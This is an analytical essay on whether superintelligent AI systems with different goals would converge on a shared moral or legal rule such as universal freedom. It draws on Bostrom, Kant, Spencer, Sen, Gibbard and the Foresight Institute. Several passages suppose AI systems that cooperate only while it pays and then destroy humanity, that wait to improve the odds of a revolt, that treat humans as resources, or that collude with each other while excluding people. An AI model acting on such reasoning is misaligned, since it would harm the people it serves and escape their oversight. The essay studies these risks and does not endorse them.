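# Would superintelligent agents with different goals adopt a shared moral or legal standard?

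## The claim and what it requires

Some writers on advanced AI hold that highly capable AI systems with different goals would adopt common rules for dealing with one another and so would not go to war. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, considers something like this a real possibility among very advanced civilisations. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, makes a related argument from self-interest, that agents competing for power may each expect to gain more from compromise than from a winner-takes-all fight. One possible rule is universal freedom, under which each agent may pursue its own ends as far as is compatible with the same freedom for every other agent. Glisic's *Freedom Is All We Need* also builds on freedom, but as a goal that people would install in every system.

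Suppose one company builds a system to compute the decimals of pi, and another builds one to make paperclips. Both systems become far more capable than their makers and come to depend on the same large power station. The pi system wants the electricity for processors, the paperclip system wants it for furnaces, and neither values what the other makes. They could fight over the station and risk wrecking it, or they could keep to a rule such as half the output each. The claim is that they would find such a rule and keep to it, as would other sufficiently capable agents, whatever their goals.

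### Intelligence and goals

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote of machines with "general intellectual capabilities far outstripping those of humans", which excludes a chess program because it outstrips humans at only one thing. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, takes intelligence to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from means to ends. A system with this skill will be very good at working out what it would lose in a war with a rival and what the rival will probably do. The definition leaves open whether the system would also see that the war is wrong, or care.

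An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means. For the pi system, digits are a final goal and electricity is an instrumental one. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain instrumental goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are survival, keeping one's final goals unaltered, better cognition, better technology and more resources. This is why the two systems conflict over the power station even though their final goals are unrelated. The thesis is least developed for agents with rivals, which is the case the claim depends on. Bostrom argues for unlimited resource acquisition mainly in the case of a single superintelligence without serious rivals, and he writes that possible rivals complicate the matter "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend".

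The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom allows for some exceptions: a very simple system may lack the memory for very complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible, so it can't be used to predict which goals the builders of AI will produce. *The technology of liberalism* attributes one argument for the thesis to the school of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky: failed predictions correct false beliefs, but nothing comparable corrects a goal. A system that wants paperclips will soon find out if it misjudges the output of a power station, but it will not discover a fact that makes it want something else. Philosophers dispute the thesis, but the claim about shared rules is most interesting if the thesis is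 true, because agents that all came to care about the same things would have less need of a rule.

### Different destinations, one side of the road

Different final goals do not by themselves rule out a shared rule. Drivers with different destinations, for example, keep to the same side of the road. The philosopher David Lewis built his account of convention on cases like this one. In his central game, as *Convention for One Thought* (2026) presents it, two players choose between two options, and each gets 1 if their choices match and 0 if they do not. Two drivers each get 1 if both keep right or both keep left, wherever they are going. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarizes Lewis's view of a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. It is arbitrary because another solution would have worked, and self-perpetuating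 because nobody has a reason to abandon it while everyone else follows it.

The comparison supports less than it seems to. One of Lewis's conditions is that everyone has approximately the same preferences over all the possible combinations of actions. Drivers meet this condition because they all rank "everyone on the right" and "everyone on the left" far above a mixture. The two systems at the power station do not meet it, because the pi system prefers a split of ninety to ten in its own favour to an even one, while the paperclip system prefers the even split. Each system would also like to ignore a split while the other respects it, whereas no driver wants to be the only one on the left.

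Rules can also arise over contested goods. The economist Robert Sugden gives the example of a rule that whoever already holds a disputed item fights to keep it and the newcomer gives way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this example as an objection to Lewis. If the newcomer would lose more by fighting than by giving way, neither party gains by breaking the rule, and they need not agree on what the item is for. The rule suits the parties less well than the rule of the road does, because each would rather the others always gave way, and the benefits go to whoever got there first.

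### What would have to converge

"Convergence" can mean at least three things here, and evidence for one of them may be poor evidence for the others.

The claim can mean that the systems come to share final goals. In the 2024 paper, Bostrom suggests that sufficiently enlightened individuals might tend towards a universal set of preferences, or that advanced societies might drift towards shared values once they can redesign themselves. He adds that, for all anyone now knows, AI systems that don't turn out as their builders intended might nearly all go wrong in the same direction. But in his 2012 paper he argues that an agent that changes its final goals will probably achieve less of what it now wants, which gives it a reason to keep them. Matching goals would not guarantee peace either. Two systems that each aim to own the world's largest stock of paperclips have identically worded goals,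 but they can't both succeed, which gives them a reason to fight.

It can also mean that the systems keep their separate goals and arrive at the same rule. Bostrom treats this as a different mechanism, in which parties with divergent preferences coordinate by dealing directly or by modelling one another's choices. The claim is about this kind of convergence, in which agents with different initial goals or designs arrive at the same rule without being given it. The last condition excludes cases where the rule was trained in. If one laboratory trains both systems to divide electricity equally, their agreement is evidence about the laboratory's training and hardly any evidence about what intelligent agents would work out for themselves. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a reply to Bostrom from early 2026, objects that he assumes a lot about the motives of such systems and about whether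 very different minds would come to think alike.

The claim also requires the systems to comply with the standard. The two systems could both conclude that an even split is the right rule, announce it, and still each draw extra current at night. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people in the far future will aim at what is good, makes a similar distinction. The convergence it requires is widespread, accurate and motivational, meaning that most people with power must reach the correct moral view and be moved to act on it. The claim about AI systems does not require the shared view to be correct, but it does require the motivation, because the claimed result is peace. An argument that every superintelligence would recognise the same rule must therefore also show that they would follow it.

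### Moral and legal standards

Agents have different reasons to comply with moral and legal standards. They follow a moral standard because they think it is right. A legal standard is public and enforced, so agents can find out what it requires and expect a penalty for breaking it. That penalty no longer deters an agent whose breach would go unnoticed, or one that has grown too strong for the penalty to matter, but such an agent would still have its moral reason to comply with a standard it thinks is right.

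Bostrom makes a related distinction between prudential and moral reasons for respecting norms. Prudential reasons concern the consequences for oneself. To illustrate moral reasons, he imagines a traveller in a sleeping compartment whose companions have all asked to keep the window open. The traveller may have a moral reason to leave it open even if he is strong enough to impose his will on the others.

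A legal standard is easier to expect from an arbitrary superintelligence than a moral one, because it requires only prudential reasons, which any agent with goals has. Bostrom argues similarly that a later and better informed human civilisation should be more likely to follow the norms if prudence is enough to recommend them, but that if following them takes moral motivation, "this is not a given". Prudence, however, lasts only as long as the incentives do. Bostrom's 2012 paper describes a system that wants decimals of pi and cooperates with humans while cooperation yields more decimals. Once it expects to get more by destroying humanity, its behaviour changes at once. Enforcement also requires an enforcer. In an example from the 2024 paper, two countries at war may both wish for an arbitrator powerful enough to make them stop, but that does not mean one exists.

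In practice the distinction can be unclear. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, because people who see a breach punish, reproach or distrust the offender. An agent might also make honouring its commitments one of its final goals for purely prudential reasons, so that others who can verify the change will deal with it. Bostrom mentions this as one of the few situations in which an agent would have reason to change its final goals.

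### The prisoner's dilemma

The road game is easy because following the rule is already in each player's interest. The standard model of the harder case is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. At the power station, cooperating means drawing no more than half the current, and defecting means seizing as much as possible, which damages the station. Each cell lists the pi system's payoff first and the paperclip system's second.

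| | Paperclip system cooperates | Paperclip system defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Pi system cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Pi system defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the paperclip system cooperates, the pi system gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the paperclip system defects, the pi system gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The pi system does better by defecting in both cases, and the same reasoning holds for the paperclip system. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains, the dilemma arises, whatever the exact numbers, whenever a lone defector gets the most, followed by two cooperators, then two defectors, then a lone cooperator.

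An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, since a system that switched to cooperation by itself would fall from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, since a system that switched to defection would rise from 3 to 5. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change can make one party better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto-optimal, because moving from 1 each to 3 each would benefit both systems. Mutual cooperation is, but so are the two lopsided outcomes, because any change from 5 and 0 would leave the winner with less. Pareto-optimality therefore rules out waste but still allows one side to take everything. If the systems took turns seizing the station, each would average 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

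Unselfish agents can face the dilemma too. The payoffs measure success by each player's own goal, and the argument does not require a common unit for comparing the two players' payoffs. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, describes a case in which humanity and a paperclip-making agent both want a substance that cures a fatal disease. If both cooperate, two billion people live and the agent gains two paperclips. If only the humans seize the substance, three billion live and the agent gains none. If only the agent seizes it, nobody is saved and the agent gains three. If both seize it, one billion live and the agent gains one. In this case, the humans' concern for other people strengthens their temptation to defect.

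Intelligence does not by itself lead the players to cooperate. The argument for defecting requires only that each player knows its own payoffs, and a superintelligence can understand those at least as well as anyone. Proposed solutions either change the game, by adding future encounters, penalties or commitments that the other side can check, or change how the players reason about each other's choices.

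### Three questions for the claim

In the dilemma, agents that expect to get 1 without a shared rule have a motive to want one, because they would get 3 with it. A system that expects to take the whole station without much of a fight lacks that motive, because it expects 5 without the rule.

The two systems could both want a rule to end their fight over the power station and still disagree about which rule to adopt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem, in which two people want to dine together but prefer different restaurants. Meeting at the first restaurant is worth 2 to one person and 1 to the other, meeting at the second reverses those values, and failing to meet is worth nothing to either. An even split, a split in proportion to need and a rule that favours the earlier arrival would each end the fight over the power station, but the two systems have no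 reason to rank the three alike.

The rule might not cover humans. The table includes only the two systems because each can damage the other's prospects, and it leaves out the people who used to get their electricity from the same station. The systems could keep a perfect peace with each other and still leave those people without power. Bostrom remarks that to an agent whose goal is to compute pi, human beings might be a threat and are certainly physical resources.

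## Universal freedom as the candidate rule

Universal freedom is an obvious candidate for the rule that the two systems at the power station need. It would let the pi system compute as many decimals as it likes and the paperclip system make as many paperclips as it likes, as long as each leaves the other the same freedom. Neither has to value or understand the other's goal. They would find it much harder to share a rule such as "maximise happiness", because it would require both to pursue a goal that neither has.

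An agent can also follow the rule without knowing what other agents want, and it can often tell whether they are following it by watching what they do.

But a rule can be neutral between goals and still restrict some agents more than others. A system that calculates pi and can always use more processors loses useful metal whenever it leaves some for paperclips, which have no value to it. A system whose final goal is that no paperclips exist anywhere is even worse off, since it can hardly pursue that goal without interfering with those who make them. Universal freedom therefore requires each agent to let others pursue their goals, though not to adopt those goals itself.

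### Kant and Spencer

The best-known philosophical form of the rule is Immanuel Kant's universal principle of right, from the *Doctrine of Right* (1797). It counts an action as right if the action is compatible with everyone's freedom under one law that applies to all. Freedom here means "independence from the constraint of another's will", in the translation that *Immanuel Kant's Theory of Justice* uses. Running a furnace on one's own share of the current meets this standard, but cutting a neighbour's cable does not, because if everyone were free to cut cables, nobody would be free to use their own.

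The principle leaves everyone free to choose what to live for. Kant, in *On the Relationship of Theory to Practice in Political Right*, writes that "each may seek his happiness in whatever way he sees fit", provided that others can do likewise under a general law. He contrasts this with a paternal government, which treats its subjects as a father treats his children.

Kant's principle also concerns conduct, not motives. *The Moral Foundation of Right* explains that Kant divides morality into right, which others may enforce, and ethics, which they may not. A system that leaves its neighbour's cable alone out of fear complies as fully as one that does so out of respect, which makes the principle easier to extend to agents with unfamiliar motives. But the principle authorises force against violators, since Kant thought that coercion which removes an obstacle to freedom is consistent with freedom.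 Two systems could both accept the principle and still fight, each believing that the other had broken it first.

It is less clear whether the two systems are the kind of agent Kant had in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*, he held that every rational being has an innate right to freedom, which suggests that being human is not required. But his account of right concerns embodied persons who can set their own ends and who cannot avoid one another because they share a finite surface. The pi system shares that surface and sets itself countless instrumental goals, but it did not choose its final goal and does not want to revise it. A Kantian who thinks that setting ends includes being able to give them up would say that the system falls outside the principle. Whether reason would lead such a system to accept the principle is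 a separate question. The philosopher Alan Gewirth, for one, tried to derive a right to freedom from the mere fact of acting for a purpose.

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer reached nearly the same formula in *Social Statics* (1851). His law of equal freedom allows everyone to do what they will, provided they do not infringe the equal freedom of anyone else. FEE's *Immanuel Kant and the Philosophy of Freedom* applies Spencer's phrase to Kant as well, and likens the idea to the non-aggression principle of modern libertarians. Spencer began from happiness, which he thought people could reach only by exercising their faculties, while Kant refused to base right on happiness at all. Spencer said he learned only decades later that Kant had anticipated him. Their agreement from different premises is a small piece of evidence for convergence, but not a strong one, because both were Europeans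 who wrote after a long debate about natural rights, and two superintelligences might share no such background.

Spencer noticed a difficulty in his own formula. If A may strike B and B may equally strike A, neither claims more freedom than the other, so the formula seems to permit a brawl. In *Justice* (1891) he replied that the formula is meant to let each person carry on their life, which an exchange of blows prevents. The reply is sensible, but it adds to the formula. "Everyone may seize what they can" also gives every agent the same freedom, so a system that accepts equal freedom must also accept some account of which freedoms count before it is committed to peace.

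### Voluntary dealing among unlike minds

A proposal from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies emerging technology, applies a similar idea directly to advanced AI. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann begin by observing that civilisation already combines the efforts of people and institutions with different goals. They call civilisation a superintelligence, in a looser sense than the one used above, because it solves far more problems than any individual could. It has no overall goal. Its members make requests of one another, and where dealing is voluntary, each takes part only if it expects to benefit. Voluntary exchanges therefore tend to make someone better off and nobody worse off, though they almost always qualify this claim with the word "imperfectly".

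They propose to admit AI systems on the same terms. Many systems, deployed by different parties for different ends, would enter as "non-coercive entities", and none could dominate. Designers would then not have to settle what humans ultimately value before the technology arrives, a deadline Peterson and her co-authors consider hopeless. Foresight Institute's *9. Welcome New Players*, a chapter of a later book that develops the proposal, even suggests that "we need not worry about their goal structure" as long as AI systems pursue their goals in a voluntary world with many centres of power. On this view, a drive to acquire resources does no harm if trade is the only way to acquire them.

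Most of the difficulty is in that condition, because a system that can take what it wants needs a reason not to. Duettmann (2025) argues in *2. Skim the Manual* that an agent that makes an exception for itself weakens a norm that also protects it, and invites others to strike first. She compares voluntary dealing to a river that two armies accept as a border because each expects the other to accept it. This reasoning holds for an agent that is one among many, but she concedes that the shared expectation can collapse if one entity grows until the rest of the world is not much bigger than it is.

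Peterson and colleagues also argue from history that large institutions are already superintelligences with diverse interests, and that civilisation has survived them largely successfully. This support is weaker than it appears, because companies and states consist of people, who need food, sleep and one another's labour. An institution that broke every rule would soon meet resistance from its own staff. Two software systems that can run their own power station do not face that constraint, so the record of institutions may be weak evidence about them.

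The Foresight proposal is more a plan than a forecast. It calls for people to build secure computers and systems of mutual monitoring, so that voluntary dealing becomes the best strategy for whatever minds come later. It does not claim that those minds would arrive at the rule without these arrangements.

### Glisic's single objective

Leo Glisic's LessWrong post *Freedom Is All We Need* is also a design proposal, not a prediction that superintelligences will settle on freedom. Its two halves make separate arguments, which Glisic asks readers to judge independently.

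Glisic argues that a lone superintelligence with a badly chosen objective can be patient because it does not age. If a revolt against humanity has a 95% chance of success now, the system may wait a century or more to raise the chance to 99% or 99.99%. If it has rivals, it can no longer wait safely, because another system may overtake it. Glisic expects rival systems to reduce this danger by openly sharing their objectives and allying with those whose objectives are most like their own. A footnote adds that such alliances are possible only if the systems cannot deceive each other, which they might ensure by provably sharing their source code. Glisic concludes that humans should designate one objective for all superintelligences and empower them to prevent the deployment of any system with a different one.

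In Glisic's view, agents with similar goals make peace and agents with different goals are a threat, so the remedy is to remove the difference. This is nearly the reverse of the claim about shared rules. The systems also would not grant one another universal freedom, because those with the approved objective would suppress the rest.

The other half proposes the objective. Glisic defines freedom as the extent to which a person can exercise their values, and conjectures that people's feeling of freedom is the best available summary of everything they value. Each person would have a score between 0 and 1 for how free they feel, perhaps based on asking them from time to time. The systems would maximise the sum of the scores, with a correction for population size and more weight for older people up to a certain age. Some restrictions, including bans on lying and harming people, would apply whatever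 the total. Glisic admits that it might be easier for a system to make people feel free, with drugs or brain implants, than to make them free. Only humans have scores, so the objective does not include the systems' own freedom.

A commenter on the post objected that one person's freedom to bring about a future with X is incompatible with another's freedom to bring about a future without it. Glisic agreed that many such clashes would occur, but answered that the system would have an incentive to find ways to serve both people. Perhaps each would get 70% of their values fulfilled at first, then 75% and later 80% as the system became more inventive.

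The answer works where the thing in dispute can be divided or replaced, as when two people want the same stretch of lakeside and the system can build a second lake, but not where the dispute is a yes-or-no matter, such as whether anyone mines a particular mountain. Adding up scores also doesn't favour an even compromise, since two people at 0.7 each and two people at 0.9 and 0.5 both total 1.4. The commenter also asked what would happen to people whose wishes were contradictory or took many resources to fulfil. Glisic replied that a person whose values keep changing would, and should, receive less of the system's effort until they became more consistent. That follows from maximising a total, but it gives up the idea that everyone has an equal claim to freedom.

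### What counts as being free

Agents that agreed on equal freedom could still mean different things by "free". On the most familiar view, an agent is free if nobody interferes with what it does. Republican political philosophers think freedom requires more than this, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow has applied their argument to AI.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, builds on Philip Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination. According to Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interfering party to consider the interests of those affected, as they themselves judge them. The capacity to interfere is enough for domination, even if it is never used. A kind owner may give a dog the run of the house, but the dog has it only as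 long as the owner allows. Sparrow argues that humans would be in the same position under a benevolent superintelligence. Even if it never harmed anyone, it could, and people would have to spend their lives trying to stay in its favour.

He considers the reply that designers might guarantee that the system would never want to act against human interests. He answers that domination depends on what a powerful agent could do if it wanted to, whatever it wants, so only a system that *could not* turn against people would leave them free. He doubts that such limits are achievable and concludes that a real risk of superintelligence is a strong reason to halt the research that might lead to it.

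A shared rule would require much more of a superintelligence if it protected freedom as non-domination rather than freedom as non-interference. Non-interference requires only that the superintelligence refrain from interfering with others, while non-domination requires it to give up its unchecked power over them or submit to some check on that power. An agent that wants resources and security has much more reason to resist the stricter standard. Two systems of similar strength might meet that standard because each could resist the other, but humans could not protect themselves from either system this way.

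Freedom can also mean having a wide range of options. Researchers in artificial life have a measure for something close to this, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005 under the name empowerment. It is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry to its own later observations:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is the agent's action, S is what its sensors register afterwards, I is the mutual information between the two in bits, and the maximum is taken over all probability distributions p(a) over the available actions. If each action always has the same result, E is the base-two logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. A paperclip system that can put its factory into eight distinguishable states has an empowerment of 3 bits. If an ore shortage leaves it only two, its empowerment falls to 1 bit. Unreliable control also lowers empowerment.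 A switch with two settings gives 1 bit if it always works, about half a bit if a rival secretly reverses it 11% of the time, and nothing if the rival reverses it half the time, because the setting then has no effect on the odds of either outcome.

Empowerment makes no reference to an agent's goal, so it seems well suited to comparing very different minds, but for the same reason it ignores how much the agent values each option. A choice of eight paint colours for the factory roof counts as 3 bits, the same as a choice of eight production levels, although a paperclip system would give up all the colours for one more level of production. The figure also depends on how far ahead one looks and how fine the sensors are.

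The three meanings lead to different answers about the same conduct. In the following cases, the pi system acts and the question is how free that leaves the paperclip system.

| Conduct of the pi system | Non-interference | Non-domination | Range of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the other's cable when it pleases | Unfree | Unfree | Smaller |
| Could cut the cable at will, but never does | Free | Unfree | Unchanged |
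| Buys all the spare ore at the market price | Free | Arguably free | Smaller |

A weak system has reason to prefer non-domination to non-interference, and a strong one the reverse. Both could sincerely announce the same rule and still disagree about whether the pi system had broken it in the second case.

### Who owns what nobody owns yet

Whether one agent has interfered with another depends on what belongs to whom. Suppose the two systems have settled their dispute over the power station and both reach an unclaimed asteroid rich in metal. Universal freedom lets each of them pursue its own ends there, but they cannot both use the same metal. Universal freedom is consistent with the asteroid belonging to the pi system because it arrived first, in which case the paperclip system interferes by landing on it. It is also consistent with the asteroid belonging to both, in which case the pi system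 interferes by fencing it off.

Spencer's career illustrates the problem. In *Social Statics* he argued that equal freedom rules out private property in land, because a landowner can exclude everyone else from the earth. By the time he wrote *Justice*, he still held the law of equal freedom but thought that land should stay in private hands, subject to the state's ultimate ownership.

Advocates of voluntary dealing recognise the gap. *7. Iterate the Game*, the last chapter of the Foresight book, says that "Voluntarism itself doesn't give us a framework of rights". The chapter treats the boundary around a person's own body as non-negotiable and every further right as a convention, so taking a cow is theft only where people already treat the cow as property. It also says there is no single unambiguous way to divide the resources of space. For software, even the boundary of the body is unclear,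 since a system may run on rented machines in several countries and copy itself to others. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has suggested that respect for boundaries could be a norm among very different agents, but they would still need to agree on where the boundaries are.

Peterson and colleagues therefore add a separate proposal for dividing what nobody owns. They criticise the traditional practice of acquiring empty land by settling it, because would-be owners waste resources racing to be first. They prefer Inheritance Day, an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler. On a chosen date, every living human would receive an equal, tradeable share of the universe's unclaimed resources. A trust would release most of each share gradually, to protect people with no experience of such wealth from early mistakes. The main purpose is to give humans something to exchange once machines have made their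 labour worthless.

They support the proposal with their version of the Coase theorem, under which trade leads to a Pareto-efficient result whatever the initial distribution, provided that titles are clear and transaction costs negligible. The theorem is a reason to have some clear division, but not a reason to choose this one, because it holds for every division. An equal split among humans, an equal split among AI systems and a grant of everything to the pi system would all allow efficient trade afterwards. But the parties care a great deal about which division they get, and it is hard to see why a superintelligence that reached an asteroid first would independently conclude that the asteroid belonged in equal parts to eight billion people.

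### Sen's paradox

Problems remain even when everyone knows what belongs to whom. The economist Amartya Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that respecting even very small liberties can conflict with respecting preferences that everybody shares.

Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sexual content. There are three possible outcomes: Prude reads it (*a*), Lewd reads it (*b*), or nobody reads it (*c*). Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it, so he ranks *c* over *a* over *b*. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but would enjoy the thought of Prude having to read it even more, and thinks it would be a waste if nobody read it, so he ranks *a* over *b* over *c*.

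Now suppose that each person has one minimal liberty, which is to decide whether he himself reads the book.

- Between *a* and *c*, the only question is whether Prude reads. He prefers not to, so *c* is better than *a*.
- Between *b* and *c*, the only question is whether Lewd reads. He prefers to, so *b* is better than *c*.
- Between *a* and *b*, Prude and Lewd both prefer *a*, so by unanimity *a* is better than *b*.

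Together these make *c* better than *a*, *a* better than *b*, and *b* better than *c*. Whichever outcome one picks, another is better, either because someone's liberty requires it or because everyone prefers it. Sen proved that no method of ranking outcomes can work for every possible set of preferences, let at least two people each decide the ranking of at least one pair of outcomes, respect unanimous preferences, and always avoid cycles.

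The same pattern can arise between the two systems if each owns an old turbine and testing either one would produce useful data at some risk to the station. The pi system doesn't need the data and would prefer no test, but it would rather run one itself than trust its neighbour to do it. The paperclip system wants the data but would rather the pi system's turbine took the wear. If *a* is a test by the pi system, *b* a test by the paperclip system and *c* no test, their rankings are those of Prude and Lewd.

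A prisoner's dilemma also contains Sen's cycle whenever the choice to cooperate or defect is each player's own business. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the pi system prefers defecting alone to mutual cooperation (5 instead of 3), so its liberty requires ranking that outcome above mutual cooperation. Given that the pi system defects, the paperclip system prefers to defect too (1 instead of 0), so its liberty requires ranking mutual defection above the pi system defecting alone. But both systems prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so the ranking forms a cycle.

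The paradox depends on preferences about what others do with their own things. If Prude cared only about his own reading and Lewd only about his, there would be no cycle. People often answer that such preferences are meddlesome and deserve no weight. For AI systems with goals about the whole world, that would mean disregarding most of their preferences. A system that wants as many paperclips as possible, anywhere, has a preference about almost everything its neighbour does with the neighbour's own metal. Such preferences do not always produce a cycle, but one cannot assume that cycles will be rare, as one might with tolerant people.

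### Conflicting rights and two replies

Allan Gibbard found in *A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim* (1974) that somewhat stronger rights can conflict with each other even without a unanimity requirement. Suppose each agent may decide between any two outcomes that differ only in a feature of its own, such as whether it broadcasts on radio channel 1 or 2. The pi system wants to be on the same channel as the paperclip system to monitor it, and the paperclip system wants to be on a different one. The pair (1, 2) denotes the outcome in which the pi system uses channel 1 and the paperclip system uses channel 2.

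The pi system wants to match, so its right ranks (1, 1) above (2, 1) and (2, 2) above (1, 2). The paperclip system wants to differ, so its right ranks (2, 1) above (2, 2) and (1, 2) above (1, 1). Together, these rankings form a cycle: (1, 1) is better than (2, 1), which is better than (2, 2), which is better than (1, 2), which is better than (1, 1). So no outcome satisfies all the rights at once in this case, where every agent controls only its own equipment.

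Gibbard's own solution to Sen's paradox was to let people waive their rights. If Prude insists on not reading the book, Lewd will read it, the outcome Prude likes least. Prude therefore does better to waive his right and read it himself in return for Lewd's not reading, and they end at *a*, which both prefer to *b*. Agents that bargain well might be good at finding such deals. Sen was not satisfied, because someone would have to check that Prude was really reading, which means policing the private matter the right was meant to protect. Inspection might be easier between two machines. Even so, once rights can be waived, the outcome depends on what bargain the parties strike rather than on what freedom requires, and a party with less to lose can usually hold out for better terms.

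Another reply is that Sen misdescribed rights. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a right removes certain matters from society's decision rather than ranking outcomes for society, and people then do as they choose with what is theirs. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura later formalized rights in *Individual Rights Revisited* (1992) as a game form, a list of the actions open to each agent and the outcome of each combination. On this view, each agent in the radio example has a right to pick a channel but no right to match or to differ, so no choice of channels violates anyone's rights.

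This removes the contradiction, and it is probably closer to what most people mean by a right. But agents can still end up with an outcome that they all like less than another available one. If Prude declines the book and Lewd reads it, both have exercised their rights and both would have preferred *a*. In the prisoner's dilemma, both systems may act within their rights and end with 1 each. Universal freedom, understood this way, defines what agents may do to one another, but they need some other way to reach the outcomes they would all prefer.

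### Kant's answer

Kant thought agents had a duty to leave the state of nature, where each acts on its own judgement, and to enter a civil condition with public institutions. He did not expect them to apply his principle on their own. In *Force and Freedom* (2009), Ripstein reads him as identifying three defects in the state of nature, each of which makes rights to external things inconclusive without a public authority.

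One defect concerns acquisition. If the pi system lands on the asteroid and declares ownership, it claims to place every other agent under a new obligation to keep off. But under equal freedom, no agent may bind the others by its own choice alone. Kant concluded that an acquisition fully binds others only if it takes place under laws made in the name of all, which requires a legislature. He rejected the alternative, that nothing can be owned, because it would deprive everyone of the use of usable things.

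Assurance is a separate problem. The paperclip system has no duty to respect the pi system's metal until it is assured that the pi system will respect its metal in return. If it held back without that assurance, it would be putting its means at the pi system's disposal. Neither system can provide the assurance by promising, because a promise is another private act. Kant's remedy is an executive powerful enough to enforce the law against anyone.

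The remaining defect is that the systems can disagree about how a general rule applies to a particular case. Suppose they agree that each may use its own property but may not damage the other's, and then the pi system's processors warm the river that cools the paperclip system's furnaces. The pi system may consider this ordinary use while the paperclip system considers it damage, and both may be honest and well informed. Neither is entitled to impose its reading, because that would subject the other to its private judgement, so they need a court to settle the dispute.

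On Ripstein's reading, these defects would remain even among agents of perfect good will, because they do not come from wickedness or ignorance. If he is right, greater intelligence won't remove them. A superintelligence might foresee every effect of the warm water and still lack the authority to decide for both parties whether the warming is a wrong. This counts against the version of the claim in which sufficiently capable agents each work out the rule alone and reach the same answer.

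Someone who follows John Locke instead of Kant will resist the argument. Locke held that people can acquire property before any state exists, by mixing their labour with unowned things, and that they set up governments mainly because they are biased judges in their own cases and cannot enforce their rights alone. If there are such facts about ownership, very capable agents might discover them, and might need an authority much less than humans do. The case for convergence on freedom therefore depends on whether Kant or Locke is right, and better prediction would not obviously settle that disagreement.

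It is also unclear what a public authority over superintelligences would be. Kant thought that even a nation of devils could found a state if they were intelligent enough, but a state must be stronger than any of its members. Peterson and colleagues would avoid a single ruler by having many systems watch one another and jointly maintain "an effective monopoly of force". That might provide assurance, but it would not make laws about acquisition or settle disputes about the river unless the systems also agreed whose decisions on those matters to treat as final.

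## Whether reasoning alone leads to a shared morality

Two systems that calculate the decimals of pi will get the same digits, even if different companies built them and they never communicate, because there is one right answer and each can find it. If moral questions have right answers too, the two superintelligences at the power station might each discover how it ought to treat the other. Their agreement would not depend on the balance of power between them or on the kind of public authority Kant thought necessary.

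### From moral truth to moral action

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, uses the name Moral Realism Tall Order for the three assumptions behind the hope that reasoning alone leads to a shared morality. The first is moral realism, the view that an objectively true morality exists. The second is what he calls moral cognitivism, the view that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what this morality is. The third is moral internalism, the view that any such agent that learns it will act on it. Philosophers dispute all three, and each could be false even if the others were true.

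If moral realism is false, there is no moral fact about the electricity for the two systems to discover. Even if it is true, they may be unable to discover that fact. The pi system can test a prediction about the station's output with a meter, but no instrument can measure whether a split is unfair. Mathematicians don't rely on instruments either, but they largely agree on what counts as a proof, and moral philosophers have no comparable standard. And if internalism is false, the pi system could know that seizing the station is wrong and seize it anyway.

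Humans who hope to be safe because of this argument must also assume that the true morality is good for them when a superintelligence applies it. The two systems could meet all of Häggström's conditions and live in peace even if that morality were bad for humans.

Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, about 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 41% towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The true figure is probably lower, because Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than others to reject internalism. Most of these specialists evidently don't hold the combination of views the argument requires, though a survey can't show which view is correct.

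### Judging that one ought and wanting to

Even internalism may not support the argument. In the strong form that Dung considers, anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something necessarily has a reason or a motive to do it. The standard objection is the amoralist, a person who writes excellent ethics papers and gives sound moral advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists usually accept that such people can exist but deny that they make genuine moral judgements. On their view, an amoralist who calls murder wrong is using the word as others use it, without meaning it.

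Dung considers a superintelligence that announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism allows for this and implies only that the announcement was not a sincere moral judgement, which Dung says "is not comforting".

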